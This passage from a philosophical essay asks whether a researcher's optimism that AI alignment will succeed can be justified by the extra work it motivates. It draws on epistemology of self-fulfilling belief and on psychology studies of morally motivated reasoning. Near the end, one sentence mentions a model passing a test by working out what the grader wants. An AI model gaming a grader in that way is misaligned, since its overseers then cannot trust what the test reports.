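The objection is less effective against Kelly than against Shah, because Kelly had already allowed that people can do things indirectly for a reason, like the parent who saves for years to send a child to university. Wearing wool socks and being optimistic also differ in what happens when the benefit disappears. Once your feet are too hot, you see that you have no reason to be wearing wool, and you eventually take it off. If the researcher's optimism stops being useful, she still thinks that alignment will probably be achieved, so she sees nothing to correct.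 Even if her optimism became harmful and she set out to lose it, she would be trying to stop believing something she still thought was true.

### Putting on socks and intending to

An evidentialist could reply that, strictly speaking, there are no reasons for wearing wool socks, only reasons for something earlier in the chain of causes. Rinard thinks this is hard to accept, since people constantly talk about reasons for wearing things and living in places, and she argues that the reply wouldn't help the evidentialist anyway.

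Suppose the reasons are for the bodily action of putting the socks on. Their warmth doesn't lead directly to that either, because you first form an intention, which then moves your hands. So the evidentialist has to revise the test to say that a reason must lead directly to an intention to do something, which must lead directly to doing it. The warmth of the socks passes this test. Evidence fails it because, on Shah's own account, someone who sees snow falling doesn't first form an intention to believe that it is snowing. The revised test would therefore imply that evidence is not a reason for belief.

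Suppose instead that practical reasons are reasons for intentions. Here Rinard uses the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised in 1983. A woman will receive an enormous sum if, today, she intends to drink a mug of toxin tomorrow. The toxin would give her an unpleasant couple of hours but wouldn't kill her. She will get the money for the intention even if she never drinks. So she knows there will be no point in drinking tomorrow, because by then she will have either earned the money or missed her chance. Knowing this, she seems unable to form the intention, however much she wants the money.

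If so, the benefit of having an intention can't lead directly to having it, so by the evidentialist's test the benefit isn't a reason to have the intention. An evidentialist might insist that the woman could form the intention just for the money, but then Rinard would ask why she couldn't form a belief just for money. Rinard concludes that if the test is right, there are no practical reasons for anything.

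That conclusion is too strong. In the toxin puzzle, the benefit comes from intending to drink the toxin, not from drinking it. The warmth of wool socks is a benefit of wearing them, and it does lead you directly to an intention to wear them, so it passes the test as a reason for that intention. Rinard notes that Shah himself has argued that the benefits of merely intending something aren't reasons to intend it. Shah can treat the prize for intending to drink like a prize for believing, and still allow practical reasons for intentions. But he would have to deny that there is, strictly, any reason to wear wool socks, which is hard to accept.

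He could avoid this by saying that a reason may lead either directly to a response, as evidence does, or to an intention that the person then carries out. But the researcher could also carry out an intention to become more optimistic, by spending a year among optimists. An evidentialist who wants to exclude her hours as a reason to believe has to explain why spending that year differs from going to the sock drawer.

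### Reasoning well

Way (2016), in *Two Arguments for Evidentialism*, thinks that evidentialists need a different test, because people can reason from benefits to beliefs if they reason badly enough. His example is Carl, who believes that if God exists, believing in God will make him happy. Carl also believes that believing in God will make him happy, and he concludes that God exists. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone commits the same fallacy if he knows that rain makes the street wet, sees a wet street and concludes that it rained, when a burst pipe could also have made it wet.

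The researcher could make Carl's mistake. She might think that optimism will help her to work if alignment is going to be achieved, notice that optimism does help her to work, and conclude that alignment is going to be achieved. She would then have reasoned from a benefit of the belief to the belief itself.

An evidentialist might answer that nobody can reason in this way while consciously judging that the benefit has no bearing on the conclusion. Way thinks this is probably right. It is hard to imagine someone concluding that a coin will land tails because it landed heads last time, while also thinking that the last toss has no bearing on the next. But to exclude benefits as reasons on this basis, the evidentialist would have to claim that a reason must be able to guide a person while she is making a true judgment about what it supports. Way sees no good case for this requirement. A tennis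 player may have good reasons to play a well-placed return even if she can't play it while thinking about whether to.

Way therefore holds that a reason for a belief must be a premise of good reasoning towards it, not just of reasoning that someone could do. He supports this with a story in which Holmes, Watson and Jones all know the same facts about a crime. Holmes infers from the facts that Smith is guilty, by subtle and faultless reasoning. Watson can't follow that reasoning but reaches the same conclusion by a fallacy. Jones can't follow it either, and he wouldn't make Watson's mistake. If a reason only had to be something a person could reason from, the facts could be a reason for Watson to believe that Smith is guilty but not for Jones, only because Watson reasons carelessly.

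A pragmatist might say that reasoning from the longer hours optimism would make a researcher work to the conclusion that alignment will be achieved is good because it would do so much good. Way replies that he means good as reasoning, and benefits don't make reasoning better in that sense, just as beauty doesn't make a toaster better as a toaster. *What is Good Reasoning?* (McHugh and Way 2016) proposes that good reasoning takes a person from fitting, or correct, attitudes to further fitting attitudes, other things equal. The researcher's reasoning doesn't meet this standard, because she can be right that optimism would make her work longer hours and wrong that alignment will be achieved, even when nothing unusual has happened.

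In his 2016 paper on evidentialism, Way relies on a simpler principle, that reasoning from one belief to another is good only if the corresponding argument is good. "Optimism would keep me working, so alignment will be achieved" is a terrible argument. Way recognises that a committed pragmatist can reject one of his premises. Logins would reject the claim that a reason for a belief must be a premise of good reasoning towards it.

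Rinard objected to an earlier version of Way's argument, saying that no reasoning, good or bad, leads directly to wearing wool socks. In a footnote, Way suggests an answer that starts from a weaker principle, that a reason for something must be able to be *your* reason for it. The warmth of wool can be your reason for wearing it. But apart from special cases such as perception and memory, a consideration can be your reason for believing something only if you could reason from it. On this view, the demand for reasoning applies to believing but not to wearing socks.

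This allows warmth to be a reason to wear wool socks, but a pragmatist can reject what it says about belief. After her year among optimists, the researcher might say that she is optimistic because it keeps her working, just as you might say that you are wearing wool because it keeps you warm. Rinard thinks pragmatists can point to cases of people believing things for practical reasons. To resist this, Way needs an independent argument for treating belief differently.

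### Why believing isn't like wearing socks

Hieronymi's account doesn't require every reason to lead directly to what it supports, and it can explain why reasons for wearing the socks take longer to have their effect than reasons for belief. When you settle the question of whether to wear the socks, you form an intention to wear them, but you still have to go to the drawer. The researcher already has a belief about whether alignment will be achieved once she has settled that question.

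The account also applies to the toxin case. Intending to drink the toxin means having settled whether to drink it. The money bears only on whether the intention would be good to have, so the woman is in the same position as the terrible liar who, because of the mob's threat, needed to believe that the butler did it.

Hieronymi therefore escapes Rinard's objection, but she doesn't refute pragmatism. She agrees that the hours count in favour of optimism, because they bear on whether optimism would be good to have. Rinard could reply that by a reason to believe she only means a reason to think that optimism is a state worth getting into, as wearing wool socks is. The comparison with socks can support that claim, but it can't show that the hours bear on whether alignment will be achieved.

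### Transparency without evidentialism

Shah relies on the principle that reasons must be able to move people, but he also explains transparency by the standard that a belief is correct only if it is true.

A pragmatist can accept this standard of correctness and still think that benefits are reasons for belief. A diving judge considers only the dive, because a score is correct only if it fits the dive. If a gunman threatened to shoot a spectator unless the judge gave a poor dive a ten, the dive would still deserve a low score, but the judge would have an excellent reason to give the ten. Similarly, truth might be the only standard for correct belief even if other things count in favour of having a belief. Evidentialists will answer that awarding a ten is an action, so it can have practical reasons that a belief can't. They may be right, but Shah's explanation was supposed to establish this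 difference between action and belief.

His principle about reasons can also cause trouble for evidentialists. If no amount of study would enable Jones to follow Holmes's reasoning, that reasoning can't lead him from the facts to the belief that Smith is guilty, even if the facts prove it. The facts then seem to be no reason for him to believe it. That result is compatible with Shah's claim that only evidence can be a reason for belief, because he doesn't say that all evidence is a reason. But it is awkward for evidentialists who also hold that people ought to believe whatever their evidence supports.

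Oliveira's *Deontological Evidentialism and Ought Implies Can* raises another difficulty for such evidentialists. Karen is a kleptomaniac who can't help stealing a watch when she thinks nobody will catch her. Some people think she still ought not to steal it. If they also think that what a person ought to do is whatever she has most reason to do, they must accept that Karen has a reason she can't act on, and they should then reject the principle that reasons must be able to move people. Others will say that Karen has no obligation because she has no control. According to Oliveira, they should doubt either transparency itself or its use in showing that people ought to follow their evidence.

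Shah also claimed that pragmatists have no good explanation of transparency. Nicole Dular and Nikki Fortier offer an evolutionary one. *Debunking Doxastic Transparency* (Sullivan-Bissett 2022) describes and criticises it. If the evidence suggests that a tiger is over the hill, it is dangerous to let your other aims affect whether you believe it. On their account, true beliefs nearly always help people to survive, so natural selection favoured minds that respond only to evidence when deliberating about what to believe. A pragmatist can say that this useful but crude disposition makes us ignore some good reasons for belief.

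Sullivan-Bissett objects that useful false beliefs are more common than Dular and Fortier suppose. Unrealistically positive beliefs about oneself, for example, can lead people to do things that benefit them. If natural selection favoured such beliefs, our minds didn't evolve to track truth alone. Dular and Fortier could limit their explanation to conscious deliberation, but Sullivan-Bissett says it would then be the same as one she had already published. That would hardly matter to a pragmatist who just wants an explanation, though she may not need an evolutionary one. If Hieronymi is right that believing something is simply thinking it true, benefits wouldn't settle what to believe for any creature with beliefs, however it evolved.

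In *From Impossibility to Evidentialism?*, Worsnip (2021) raises a simpler problem. People can respond directly and consciously to things that aren't good evidence, as a gambler does when he expects tails after a run of heads. At most, they can't respond this way to things they themselves consider irrelevant to whether the belief is true. So if a person's reasons depended on what could move her, the important distinction would be between what she considers relevant and what she doesn't, rather than between evidence and everything else.

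Shah's own example of Bob, who thinks that whatever is good for him is probably true, illustrates the problem. Bob is mistaken about what indicates truth, but a principle about what can move people to believe something doesn't exclude such mistakes. To exclude them, Shah has to rely on his claim about correctness or adopt something like Way's requirement that the reasoning be good.

### What people say about believing for a benefit

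Everyone in this dispute makes assumptions about how people form and judge beliefs, and psychologists have tested some of them. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, asked 839 American adults to read one of six stories in which the evidence and a moral consideration favored opposite beliefs. In one, Adam learns that police found cocaine in his old friend John's room at college. John asks Adam to believe that the cocaine isn't his, but Adam then hears that John has no roommate and has been seen with drug dealers.

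The participants first estimated the probability that an advanced AI, with all of Adam's information but none of his loyalties, would assign to John's innocence. They also gave the highest and lowest estimates consistent with the evidence, both for the AI and for Adam. Then they said what Adam ought to believe. On average across the six stories, they put the most accurate estimate of the hopeful or charitable claim at 31% and said that the character ought to put it at 41%. 53% of participants recommended a higher estimate than the one they considered most accurate, and about 17% recommended one above the range they had said the evidence allowed.

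| Claim in the story | Most accurate estimate | What the character ought to believe | Participants who went beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newlywed's marriage will last | 49% | 68% | 33% |
| A husband will survive cancer | 24% | 36% | 23% |
| An approaching Black man isn't dangerous | 30% | 39% | 14% |
| A badly behaved pupil will behave well tomorrow | 17% | 25% | 13% |
| A friend is innocent | 39% | 44% | 9% |
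| An approaching woman is a surgeon, not a nurse | 30% | 31% | 8% |

Participants went beyond the evidence most often in the stories about marriage and cancer, where they may have thought that optimism would improve the outcome. Adam's trust can't affect whether the cocaine was John's, yet 56% of those who read that story recommended a higher estimate than the most accurate one. Most of them stayed within what they thought the evidence allowed. Some may have thought that a friend should interpret the same evidence more generously. On average, participants allowed estimates of up to 54% for the characters in the stories and 50% for the AI.

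These answers show what people approve of, not how they form beliefs, as Cusimano warned in PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial*. People might also recommend optimism to others while holding themselves to a stricter standard. So Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, asked people about their own beliefs. One group of 122 adults considered nine claims, such as that God exists or that genetically modified food is safe. In another group of 225, each person considered five claims from a list of fifteen. For each claim, participants said whether they believed it, how strongly their evidence supported it and what good believing it would do.

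People mostly followed what they took to be their evidence, believing 90% of the claims that they thought it favoured and 17% of those that they thought it didn't. But in the fifth of cases where they saw the most moral value in a belief, they believed 43% of the claims that they thought their evidence didn't favour. In those cases they generally felt justified, rating themselves 4.9 out of 7 on average. Evidence that "didn't favour" a claim could be evenly balanced, so these people weren't necessarily believing against the evidence. Benefits to the believer alone, such as an easier life or being better liked, predicted little once Cusimano and Lombrozo accounted for moral value.

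One of the moral benefits on their list was that a belief would make the person more useful to society. The researcher's extra hours are this kind of benefit, so people may be more willing to count them in favour of optimism than the donor's $10,000. In the second group, participants who held a belief also divided 100 points among possible explanations for it. On average, they gave 59 points to evidence, 16 to moral benefits, 12 to other practical benefits and the rest to unspecified reasons. In three further studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo prompted morally motivated reasoning and found that people recognised its influence and approved of it. The psychologist William Jettinghoff reaches a similar view in his doctoral thesis, *Believe What You Will: Everyday Ethics of Belief Support Motivated Reasoning* (2025).

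None of this refutes Shah's claim about deliberation. The participants didn't report reasoning from the premise that believing in God would make them more helpful to the conclusion that God exists. Their beliefs may have come from upbringing or wishful thinking, which Shah allows, and they may have been guessing at why they held them. Those who said that Adam ought to trust John may have meant only that it would be good if he did.

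The findings still raise a difficulty for Shah. He says that people can't acknowledge the influence of benefits on their deliberation, but many participants named moral benefits as part of the explanation of a belief and went on holding it. If the concept of belief rules out benefits as reasons, as Shah thinks, it is also a little surprising that so many people who have the concept approve of letting benefits affect what they believe. Researchers could test his claim better by following people as they make up their minds and checking whether anyone moves from "this would be good to believe" to "this is true" while judging that the first has no bearing on the second.

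### What is left of Shah's argument

Shah hoped to show that pragmatists must accept evidentialism because they accept a certain fact about deliberation. These objections don't refute that fact, but the fact alone doesn't commit pragmatists to evidentialism. To rule out benefits as reasons for belief, evidentialists need a further claim about what makes a belief correct or what makes reasoning good. Such a claim may well be true, but a pragmatist can deny it and still accurately describe how she makes up her mind.

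Even if the pragmatist is right, the researcher can't settle the question "Will alignment be achieved?" by thinking about her fifteen hours, unless she thinks working them would affect the outcome.

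## When the benefit of a belief can be evidence that alignment will succeed

Whether the researcher's extra hours are evidence depends on which belief she is considering. They could affect whether alignment will be achieved, and they bear directly on whether she will keep working. They have much less to do with whether alignment is achievable, which is what the argument from motivation is usually about.

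### Achievable and tractable

If careful testing and slower development would produce aligned systems, then alignment is achievable, because people can take that course now. They could still take it if the researcher quit. Her extra hours make it slightly more likely that they will follow it to the end. Suppose her 0.30 for the chance of success is the product of a 0.6 credence that alignment is achievable and a 0.5 chance that people do what it takes. If greater effort raised the 0.5 to 0.55, the chance of success would rise to 0.33, but the 0.6 would stay the same.

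During those extra hours she might discover a training method that works on much stronger models. That would be good evidence that alignment is achievable, because it would show that a workable approach had been available all along. But the evidence would be the discovery itself, and she can't count it before she makes it, when she might also find a reason for pessimism.

Whether alignment will still be achievable in five years can also depend on how hard people work now, because an approach that is possible today may not be possible then if nobody does the early work. Saying that alignment will still be achievable then is therefore a prediction about what people will do in the meantime.

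Whether alignment is tractable depends on how much further work would add. Working longer doesn't increase what each hour contributes, and may reduce it if the easiest problems are solved first. But confidence could increase it if confident people do better work. In *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, one of his Gifford Lectures, the philosopher H. H. Price described Robert, who seldom succeeds at anything important because he believes he can't. Price suggests this is partly because people don't try what they think is impossible. But the thought of failing can also make a person frightened and ashamed, so that he performs badly even when he does try.

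If every alignment researcher were like Robert, hiring another thousand might achieve almost nothing, but the same thousand might achieve a good deal if they all became more confident. Alignment would then be more tractable partly because researchers believed it was. The researcher's experience is no evidence of this effect, because she has noticed only that she works longer when she is hopeful, not that she works better. Besides, Robert lacks confidence in his own ability, and he could gain it without changing his mind about how hard alignment is.

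### How much support the hours give

Holding a self-fulfilling belief makes it true or, if the belief is only partly self-fulfilling, more probable. Price thought that believing something is never enough by itself to make it true. His example is a walker who has to cross a river on a narrow plank. The walker is more likely to get across if he believes he will, but he will still fall in if he turns his head to watch a passing falcon. Price saw nothing paradoxical in belief having this effect. It would be strange if a proposition could make itself true, but believing is a state of mind, and people's states of mind affect what they do.

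The belief that alignment will be achieved could become more probable in the same way, because of the work it leads people to do. To see how much difference this makes, suppose that the chance of success rises steadily with confidence:

chance of success = a + k × c.

Here c is a credence in success, a is what the chance would be if that credence were zero, and k is how much the chance would rise if the credence went from 0 to 1. A credence is self-consistent if it equals the chance that the claim has, given that one holds that credence. So a self-consistent credence has to satisfy c = a + k × c, which gives

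c = a / (1 − k),

as long as k is less than 1.

To illustrate with invented figures, let a be 0.30. One researcher among thousands can do very little to change the outcome, so let her k be 0.00001. Her self-consistent credence is then 0.30 / 0.99999, or about 0.300003. If c is instead a credence shared by all the researchers in the field, their combined effort could matter much more. With a k of 0.10, the self-consistent credence is 0.30 / 0.90, or about 0.333.

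The field could reach that figure in steps. If everyone starts with a credence of 0.30, the chance of success is 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.30, which is 0.33. If they notice this and raise their credence to 0.33, the chance becomes 0.333, then 0.3333 after the next step. Each increase is a tenth of the one before, so the chance always stays below one third. If they raised their credence to 0.6 instead, the chance would rise only to 0.36, and they would overestimate it by 24 percentage points.

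If the researcher alone moves from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of success rises by 0.00001 × 0.3, or three in a million. If success would save eight billion lives, that increase would save 24,000 lives on average. So the same fifteen hours can be very valuable and yet provide almost no evidence that alignment will succeed. Someone impressed by how much good her optimism might do could easily overestimate how much this supports the optimism.

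The field's larger k doesn't apply to her own belief. If her colleagues are hopeful and therefore work harder, that is evidence for her that success is more likely, and she can take account of it whether or not she is hopeful herself. Her own belief has a larger effect only if other people respond to it. Price imagines a headmaster who believes that a boy, John, can win a university scholarship. John doesn't believe it, but the headmaster persuades him to sit the exam, and to his astonishment he wins. Similarly, the head of a large laboratory might raise the chance of success more by being confident than a junior researcher could, because people who don't share the head's confidence may still act on it.

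Confidence could also make success less likely. Price mentions an undergraduate who is so sure of getting a First that he stops going to lectures. If optimism made alignment researchers careless, k might be −0.10. The self-consistent credence would then be 0.30 / 1.10, or about 0.273, and the researchers' confidence would be a reason for them to lower their estimate.

### Better odds without support

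The effect of confidence may not change steadily with its level. Sometimes it depends on whether a person believes a claim, which here means that her credence in it is above 0.5. The table compares the patient from Rinard's example with two invented projects on which the success of alignment depends. Each project is led by one person whose confidence affects everyone's work.

| | Chance of success if credence is above 0.5 | Chance of success otherwise | Self-consistent credences |
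|---|---|---|---|
| Rinard's patient | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A project that needs a confident leader | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| A project that confidence makes complacent | 0.40 | 0.70 | none |

If the patient believes that she will survive, her chance is 0.20, which is far below her credence. A credence of 0.20 wouldn't match her chance either, because at that level she no longer believes that she will survive, and her chance falls to 0.05. The only credence that matches the chance it produces is 0.05. Her evidence would therefore not support the belief that she will survive, even though holding it would make her four times as likely to live.

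The complacent project resembles a case that Tal and Silva discuss in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*. A student will pass an exam only if he studies, and he will study only if he isn't sure of passing. Tal and Silva consider Earl Conee's answer that in such cases a person should suspend judgment, even though he can see that doing so makes the claim true. Conee argues that it can't be rational to accept something when you know that accepting it will make it false. This advice suits outright belief better than credence. The leader of the complacent project has no self-consistent credence to fall back on, because her chance of success is 0.70 at any credence up to 0.5.

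In the project that needs a confident leader, the leader would be well calibrated whether her credence in success was high or low. If her credence is 0.8, the chance of success is 0.8, and if her credence is 0.2, the chance is 0.2. The usual measures of accuracy also rate the two credences equally. One of them is the squared distance between the credence and the truth, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and it averages 0.16 for both. The evidence about how the outcome depends on her therefore doesn't favor either credence.

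William James gave a famous example of this kind, which Langton quotes in *Intention as Faith* (2004). A climber in the Alps can escape only by a terrible leap, unlike any he has tried before. If he is confident, he will keep his nerve and land safely, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted and then fall. James wrote, "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself", but a climber who doubts he can make the leap will also be right, because his doubt will make him fall.

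### Can a believer reason her way to the better answer?

Suppose the researcher leads the project that needs confidence, and her credence that alignment will succeed is 0.2. A credence of 0.8 would be better, but philosophers disagree about whether she could have the right kind of reason to raise hers.

H. P. Grice explained the difficulty in his 1971 British Academy lecture, *Intention and Uncertainty*. *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (Antill, 2016) uses his example. Suppose that my going to London depends on my accepting that I will go. Good evidence that I will go must then include the fact that I accept it. Other people can observe that I accept it and conclude that I will go, but I can't form the belief on that evidence, because I would already need to have the belief.

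The researcher is in the same position. She knows that if her credence were 0.8, the chance of success would be 0.8. But her credence is 0.2, so for now she has evidence only that the chance is 0.2.

David Velleman thinks this sort of objection is too strict. On his view, the point of following evidence is to arrive at true beliefs, so a rule with that purpose shouldn't stop someone from forming a belief that she knows will be true once she has formed it. When a belief would make itself true, Velleman says, a person has epistemic freedom and may believe whichever answer she prefers. He thinks people exercise this freedom constantly, since he takes an intention to be a self-fulfilling expectation that a person has because she wants it fulfilled. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate why the wanting matters with the example of an insomniac who lies awake because he expects to, and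 knows this, but who nobody would say intends to lie awake.

On Velleman's view, the researcher could move to 0.8 simply because she would like alignment to succeed. In *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018), Antill argues that Velleman confuses acquiring a true belief with believing what is true. Suppose an eccentric millionaire will give you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. Whether you believe that you will be one or that you won't, you will be right. So you can be certain of acquiring a true belief and still have no idea whether you are going to be rich. To settle that, you would need something that favoured one answer over the other. A thirsty person can have equally good reasons to choose lemonade or iced tea, since both drinks can be good, but a claim and its denial can't both be true.

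This seems right about the researcher. If someone asks her how likely alignment is to succeed, she doesn't answer by saying "whatever I say will be accurate". Her preference for success is, as Hieronymi would say, a reason to want the credence of 0.8, but it doesn't help answer that question.

### The numbers game

Reisner (2007), in *Evidentialism and the Numbers Game*, argues that evidentialists are in difficulty even when only one answer is available, rather than two. In his example, Alice wears a helmet that reads her beliefs and sends them to a computer. In five seconds, a number will appear on a screen. If she has no belief about what it will be, it will be 16. Otherwise it will be half the number she expects, plus 1. If she expects 16, she will get 9, and if she expects 9, she will get 5.5. The only number she can correctly expect is 2.

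The rule has the same form as the equation for alignment, with a = 1 and k = 0.5, which gives 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. Reisner says that if Alice ought to believe anything about the number, she ought to believe that it will be 2. But it will be 2 only if she believes it will be, so she needs evidence that she is going to believe it. If she believes only what her evidence supports, she has no such evidence until she already has some reason to expect a 2. Reisner concludes that there must be reasons for belief that are connected with truth but are not evidence, such as the fact that Alice will be right if she believes the number will be 2.

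An evidentialist might say that Alice has a reason to cause herself to believe that the number will be 2 and, being sensible, can expect to do so. That expectation would then be evidence that the number will be 2. Reisner changes the game to block this argument. If the computer detects that she caused the belief herself, it doubles her number and adds 1, so expecting 2 produces 5. She now has no reason to cause herself to believe that the number will be 2, but Reisner thinks she still has a reason to believe it.

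Another reply is that a rational person is disposed to believe something when she knows that, if she believed it, she would have sufficient evidence for it and not for anything incompatible with it. Alice knows she has this disposition, so she could predict that she will believe the number will be 2. Reisner finds this contrived. A mathematician believes that 5 + 3 = 8 because she understands addition, not because she foresees that she would have good evidence if she believed it.

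For alignment, the puzzle has little practical importance as long as confidence has a small and steady effect. Researchers can start with the evidence they have, then adjust their credence for the effort that their present confidence produces. After two adjustments, they are within a thousandth of the self-consistent credence, so someone who insisted on evidence before adjusting further would make no error that matters.

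### Deciding what is to be true

Antill rejects both Velleman's freedom and the conclusion that the evidence supports the gloomy answer. He thinks Grice's objection depends on the idea that people first collect their evidence and then work out what to believe. On that picture, the researcher starts with the fact that her credence is 0.2 and has to reason from there. But the chance of success depends on the credence she will have once she has made up her mind. To predict that credence, she has to consider how confident to be. By transparency, this leads her back to how likely success is, which depends on how confident she will be, so she never reaches an answer. Antill concludes that in such cases the evidence doesn't support belief, disbelief or suspending judgment.

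Antill fills the gap with what he calls optimistic reasons. An optimistic reason shows that it would be good if a belief were true, whereas a pragmatic reason shows that it would be good to have the belief. Kelly classed believing for an optimistic reason as wishful thinking, and Antill agrees that it usually is. But he thinks it can be a reliable way to reach the truth when the outcome depends on what the person concludes, because then she is deciding what will be true instead of discovering it. In one of his examples, a hungry child should believe that someone will feed her, because her confidence will prompt her parent to do it. Antill goes further than Velleman by saying that a person who fails to believe the better answer in such a case is making an epistemic mistake, not just missing an opportunity.

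If Antill's argument were used to support the argument from motivation, the researcher's reason to be confident would be the value of aligned AI, not the value of being motivated. The extra effort would matter only because it connects her confidence to the outcome. Antill's argument also applies only to beliefs that are enough to make themselves true, and confidence in success is not enough, since even the project with a confident leader fails one time in five. One could try applying the argument to the claim that the chance of success is 0.8, since the leader's credence would make that claim true. But it would not apply to the ordinary case, in which confidence has a small and steady effect, because only one credence is then self-consistent and she has nothing to decide.

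Someone might also be wrong about which case she is in. Langton considers a person who believes in God because he mistakenly thinks that the belief will make itself true. His reasoning may be sensible given what he thinks, since he is aiming at the truth, but his belief isn't connected to the facts. A researcher who greatly overestimated the effect of her own confidence would make a similar mistake. She needs ordinary evidence that her optimism has a large effect on alignment before Velleman's or Antill's arguments can apply to her.

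### Evidentialist replies

Marxen's *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* defends the ordinary view with an example. You have strong evidence that you will use your toothbrush again, because you aren't due to buy a new one for a month. If you came to believe that you would never use it again, you would throw it away, and your belief would be true. But it clearly isn't rational for you to believe this now.

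Marxen explains why by arguing that if it is rational for you to believe something, it is rational for you to act as if it is probably true. Likewise, if a credence of 0.8 is rational, so are the actions that make sense when the probability is 0.8. Suppose the leader of the project has good evidence that she is gloomy and that her credence will stay at 0.2. A government asks her whether it can cancel its emergency plans for a failure of alignment. Cancelling them might make sense if the chance of success were 0.8, but it would be reckless when her evidence strongly suggests that the chance is 0.2. So a credence of 0.8 isn't rational for her, although it would be accurate if she had it.

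This reply is strongest when a person can predict what she will believe. Tal and Silva point out that such cases aren't puzzling, because the prediction is evidence about the outcome. They are more interested in a person who doesn't know what she will believe and whose evidence is evenly balanced. They find that, under a fairly standard evidentialism, she should suspend judgment. But once she does, she can see that she doesn't believe the claim, and that it is therefore false. So she has to move to disbelief, where she can remain. The project leader would end up at 0.2 by the same route.

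Tal and Silva also consider a more permissive evidentialism, which allows a person to believe whatever her evidence puts her in a position to know. If she knows that a belief would make itself true, she is in a position to know it, so she may believe either answer. They think this still counts as evidentialism because "this would be true if I believed it" is evidence about the matter, but they leave open whether the view is worth accepting despite its other drawbacks.

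Pragmatists will say that if evidentialism leads the researcher to 0.2, this shows what is wrong with following the evidence. In *Impermissible Self-Rationalizing Pessimism*, Nottelmann and de Bruin (2019) describe Marc, a psychology student of normal ability who decides on poor grounds that he will never be any good at statistics. Whenever a problem isn't easy, he takes this as confirmation and hands in a blank page. His grades are terrible, and he soon has excellent evidence for his belief. They argue that he still ought not to hold it, because it is harmful and he produced the evidence by holding it.

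An evidentialist can criticise Marc for forming the belief carelessly and for not doing his homework. He is also misreading his grades, which are good evidence of how he will do if he goes on as he is, but poor evidence of how he would do if he tried. A pessimistic alignment researcher who works short weeks and makes little progress should likewise be careful not to conclude that she would make little progress if she worked more.

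### "I will keep working"

The motivational benefit bears much more directly on the truth of the claim that she will keep working. The benefit is that she keeps working, which also makes the belief true.

Suppose the researcher is considering a five-year project. If she had no confidence that she would last the five years, her chance of doing so would be 0.2, and if she were certain, it would be 0.8. If her chance rises steadily with her confidence, a is 0.2 and k is 0.6, so her self-consistent credence is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. These figures are also invented, but a k of 0.6 is far easier to imagine here than for alignment as a whole, because she can keep working without the cooperation of rival companies.

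The value of k must measure what her confidence adds to her chance of staying. If resolving to stay would make her equally likely to stay whatever she predicted about herself, her confidence adds nothing and k is zero. Her resolution would then be the evidence that she will stay.

Someone who promises to give up smoking may know that most people who try fail, and have no evidence that she is different. Marušić holds that a sincere promise requires believing that one will keep it, but he thinks it is a mistake for her to try to predict whether she will quit. He argues that when something is up to us, we should settle whether we will do it by considering our reasons for doing it. Treating one's own future conduct as just another thing to predict is a way of avoiding the decision, which Sartre called bad faith.

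On this view, the importance of alignment research can properly lead the researcher to believe that she will keep doing it. That importance is her reason for working, and when she decides to work, she forms a belief about what she will do. The same reasoning can't lead her to believe that alignment will be achieved, because that isn't up to her.

Hieronymi agrees that predicting and deciding involve different reasons, but she doesn't think people have to set their predictions aside when they decide. In *Prediction and Decision* (2026), she describes people who are confident they will do something difficult before they have decided to do it. A friend who knows you well may tell you that you will adopt a child, and you may believe her while you are still working through your reasons. The prediction doesn't prevent you from deciding, and confidence that your resolve will hold may be an important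 part of your reason to begin.

This fits the researcher well. If a half-finished project would be useless, it makes sense for her to start only if she is likely to finish. A colleague who has seen her through several bad years may give her good evidence that she will. She would still have to decide to do the work, because predicting that she will do it is not the same as deciding to. Hieronymi also doesn't think that uncertainty about an outcome shows that it depends on us. A person may have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal, whatever she does. She should plan around the risk rather than try to change it by making a decision. Similarly, we can't tell from a 30% chance that alignment will be achieved how much one researcher can affect it.

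Unfavourable predictions matter too. White (2020) argues in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* that because we are imperfect, we are responsible for managing ourselves, and this seems to require considering how we are likely to go wrong. If most people leave projects like hers after two years, the researcher would do well to find out why. She might arrange for a co-leader, or plan a long holiday at the end of the second year. These measures would make her more likely to stay and so would justify more confidence that she will, whereas reminding herself how useful that confidence is would not.

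Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul's *Grit* (2019) offers a different defence of confidence. People often abandon difficult goals because setbacks convince them that they won't succeed. Morton and Paul therefore think that grit, the capacity to persevere, involves resilience in one's beliefs. A gritty person takes her failures into account, but needs more evidence than an impartial observer would before she concludes that carrying on is hopeless. They argue that this can be rational, because evidence doesn't always dictate exactly when to change one's mind, and a person with long-term goals has reason to avoid changing it too readily.

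So if the researcher's first two experiments fail, she may be entitled to go on thinking that her approach will work, even though a colleague has begun to doubt it. After twenty failures, she isn't entitled to think so. This is the most promising way for motivation to influence belief without being evidence. It lets her keep her confidence for longer, but gives her no reason to raise it. It also suits her confidence in her own project better than her estimate for the whole field, since other people may rely on that estimate when deciding how cautious to be.

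The remaining part of the claim is that her work will help. Fifteen more hours a week make this more likely by giving her more opportunities to do something useful. But if she spends them improving a test that a model can pass by working out what the grader wants, her work may help nobody, even if she keeps every promise she made to herself.

### What the effect would have to be

The benefit is evidence that alignment will succeed only if the researcher's optimism changes what people do in ways that make success more likely, even after allowing for any carelessness that comes with confidence. She also needs evidence that she is, or will be, optimistic. Knowing what would happen if she were optimistic is not enough, as Grice's example shows.

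The amount of support is then easy to state. When confidence has a steady effect, raising a credence by some amount raises the chance of success by only k times that amount. If a is 0.30, the credence of 0.6 that would get the researcher to work longer is self-consistent only if

k = 1 − 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5.

Going from no confidence to complete confidence would have to add 50 percentage points to the chance that alignment is achieved. That is 50,000 times the effect assumed for one researcher and five times that assumed for the whole field. A smaller effect would support a smaller increase. The actual effect depends on how much harder people work when they are optimistic and how much that work achieves.

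## How much optimism adds to effort, and what it does to expert opinion

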